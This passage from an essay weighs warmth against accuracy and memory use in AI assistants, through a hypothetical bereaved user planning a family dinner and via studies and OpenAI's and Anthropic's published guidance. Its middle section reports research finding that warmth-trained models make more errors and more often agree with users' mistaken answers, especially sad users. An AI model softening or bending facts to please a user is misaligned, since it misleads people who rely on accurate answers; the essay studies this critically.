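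Defenders of a friendlier assistant can reply that Marta knows she is writing to a program. Clark argues that people deal with chatbots by keeping up a pretense, so she might take its sympathy as she would the printed verse in a condolence card. This answers the worry about deception only for users who still notice the pretense. Too much restraint can also hurt. If the assistant asks whether her father still avoids shellfish, Marta has to tell it again that he is dead.

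### What warmth costs

Researchers have studied the effects of a warm tone more than those of shared history. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on these conversations, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, and compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

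The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9). The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the average is the better guide to ordinary questions.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as a statement that the user felt sad or felt close to the model.

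| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user's emotions | 8.9 |
| How much the answer mattered | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.6 (not significant) |

In a more detailed analysis, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew most when the user sounded sad, from 6.8 points on plain questions to 11.9. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user showed deference. Expressions of closeness, anger or happiness made no reliable difference. Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. When the user added a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

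Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible for the extra errors. Apart from one small model on one test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but allowing for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. Two models trained on the same conversations with cold, direct replies did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to training, though smaller and less consistent.

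Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a model may learn this habit along with the tone. Newer models may be better at separating the two. Still, the risk is greatest when a message contains both sadness and a possible mistake, as Marta's could. She might write that she misses her father, ask whether she owes tax on the money he left, and add that she thinks she doesn't. She needs the correct answer more than comfort. But the users in this experiment expressed sadness in the question itself. The experiment didn't test whether a stored note about a death months earlier has the same effect on a model trained to be warm.

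### What warmth gains

In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, 58 people, mostly students, talked to a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0. The prompts set its warmth and its competence to minimal, medium or maximal, and each person had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations. After each pair, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change in their ratings compared with the minimal level.

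| | Closeness | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium warmth | +0.60 | +0.54 | +1.02 |
| Maximal warmth | +0.76 | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Medium competence | +0.51 | +1.97 | No reliable change |
| Maximal competence | +0.41 | +2.31 | No reliable change |

Warmth and competence both made people feel closer to the chatbot, but competence raised trust far more than warmth did. Most of the benefit of warmth came from increasing it from minimal to medium. On this evidence, a developer would gain little by making an assistant as warm as possible, and the study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that extra warmth could reduce accuracy.

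No participant became very close to the chatbot. On average, participants rated their closeness 2.5 when they discussed relationships or healthy living and 1.7 when they discussed biology or history. They had only brief exchanges and knew they were talking to an AI, so these ratings may underestimate how close people become over months.

### Warmth without familiarity

Warmth is friendliness, which an assistant can show to a stranger. Familiarity means treating someone as a person you share a past with. Marta's dinner shows that either can occur without the other.

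| | No reference to the past | Reference to the past |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Here is a menu for six, with a timetable." | "Here is a menu for six, one fewer than last year." |
| Warm | "How lovely to be hosting! Here is a menu for six." | "I hope this year is gentle on you all. Here is a menu for six." |

The worst reply is probably the neutral one that mentions last year, because it reminds Marta of the empty chair without any warmth, though nothing in it is false. The neutral reply that doesn't mention the past is safe. The warm reply about hosting is so cheerful that it could jar, and the warm reply that mentions the past might move her or upset her.

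Neither study compared replies like these. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the model's tone and sometimes added a remark about the relationship, but the model and the user had no earlier conversations. Their measure of warmth partly reflects familiarity, because it compares how likely a text is after "The friend said" and "The stranger said". But a text can score highly by sounding like a friend without referring to any shared history. Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence but not what the chatbot knew about the person. So the extra errors are evidence against a warm tone, but they do not show that an assistant should avoid using what it remembers.

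### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In early 2025 the default style was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. On 29 October 2026 the company organised the document around five values and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer, a position close to Ostrand and Berger's.

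Care is one of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as paying attention to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed "kindness" and "love humanity", and argues that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

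The revision also added a section on memories and other context. According to Cornelißen, it includes these principles:

- The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or meant for someone else.
- It should not treat a single request as a standing preference unless the user makes it one.
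- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and must not claim to have stored or forgotten something if it doesn't know.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be expensive, it should state its assumption or ask.
- It should give full and accurate answers to questions about how it used the context.

Several of these principles match what the critics want. Answering questions about context is one of Sterken and Kirkpatrick's criteria. Separating what the user said from what the assistant inferred would prevent some of the errors that Chen and colleagues found, such as treating an ignored suggestion as the user's preference. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

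In OpenAI's example of a sensitive memory, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. By the same principle, an assistant would leave the death out of a note to Ms Lindqvist explaining a slow reply in July, unless Marta asked to include it. The dinner is harder because Marta is the only reader and she supplied the information. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and help little with difficult cases, and the pregnancy example supports the complaint.

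Even so, the principles favour a reply to Marta that plans for six, doesn't suggest that her father carve, and leaves his death unmentioned. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as using context silently or naturally where possible. Wrongly staying silent is also easier to correct than offering unwanted condolences, because Marta can bring him up herself. Silent use has a drawback too. She can't see that the memory shaped the menu, so it is important that the assistant tells her if she asks.

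Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values and character the company wants the model to have. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Good character alone doesn't decide Marta's case, because a kind friend would seem cold if they didn't mention the death when they next met her, while an equally kind travel agent would seem intrusive if they did. The right response depends on which of them the model more closely resembles. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users, which is closer to friendship, but a user who returns after months for a menu may only want the kind of help a travel agent gives.

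Under Anthropic's default memory settings, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics. If a bereavement counts as one, Claude would have no record of the death unless Marta had changed the setting. It couldn't intrude by bringing up the death, but it could still suggest that her father carve. OpenAI's principles apply the restraint when the model uses a memory, so they depend more on the model's judgment but allow it to avoid making that suggestion.

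If Marta adds, "It's our first one without Dad", she has brought up the death herself, so the assistant can offer a sentence of sympathy and ask whether she would like to include a dish he liked.
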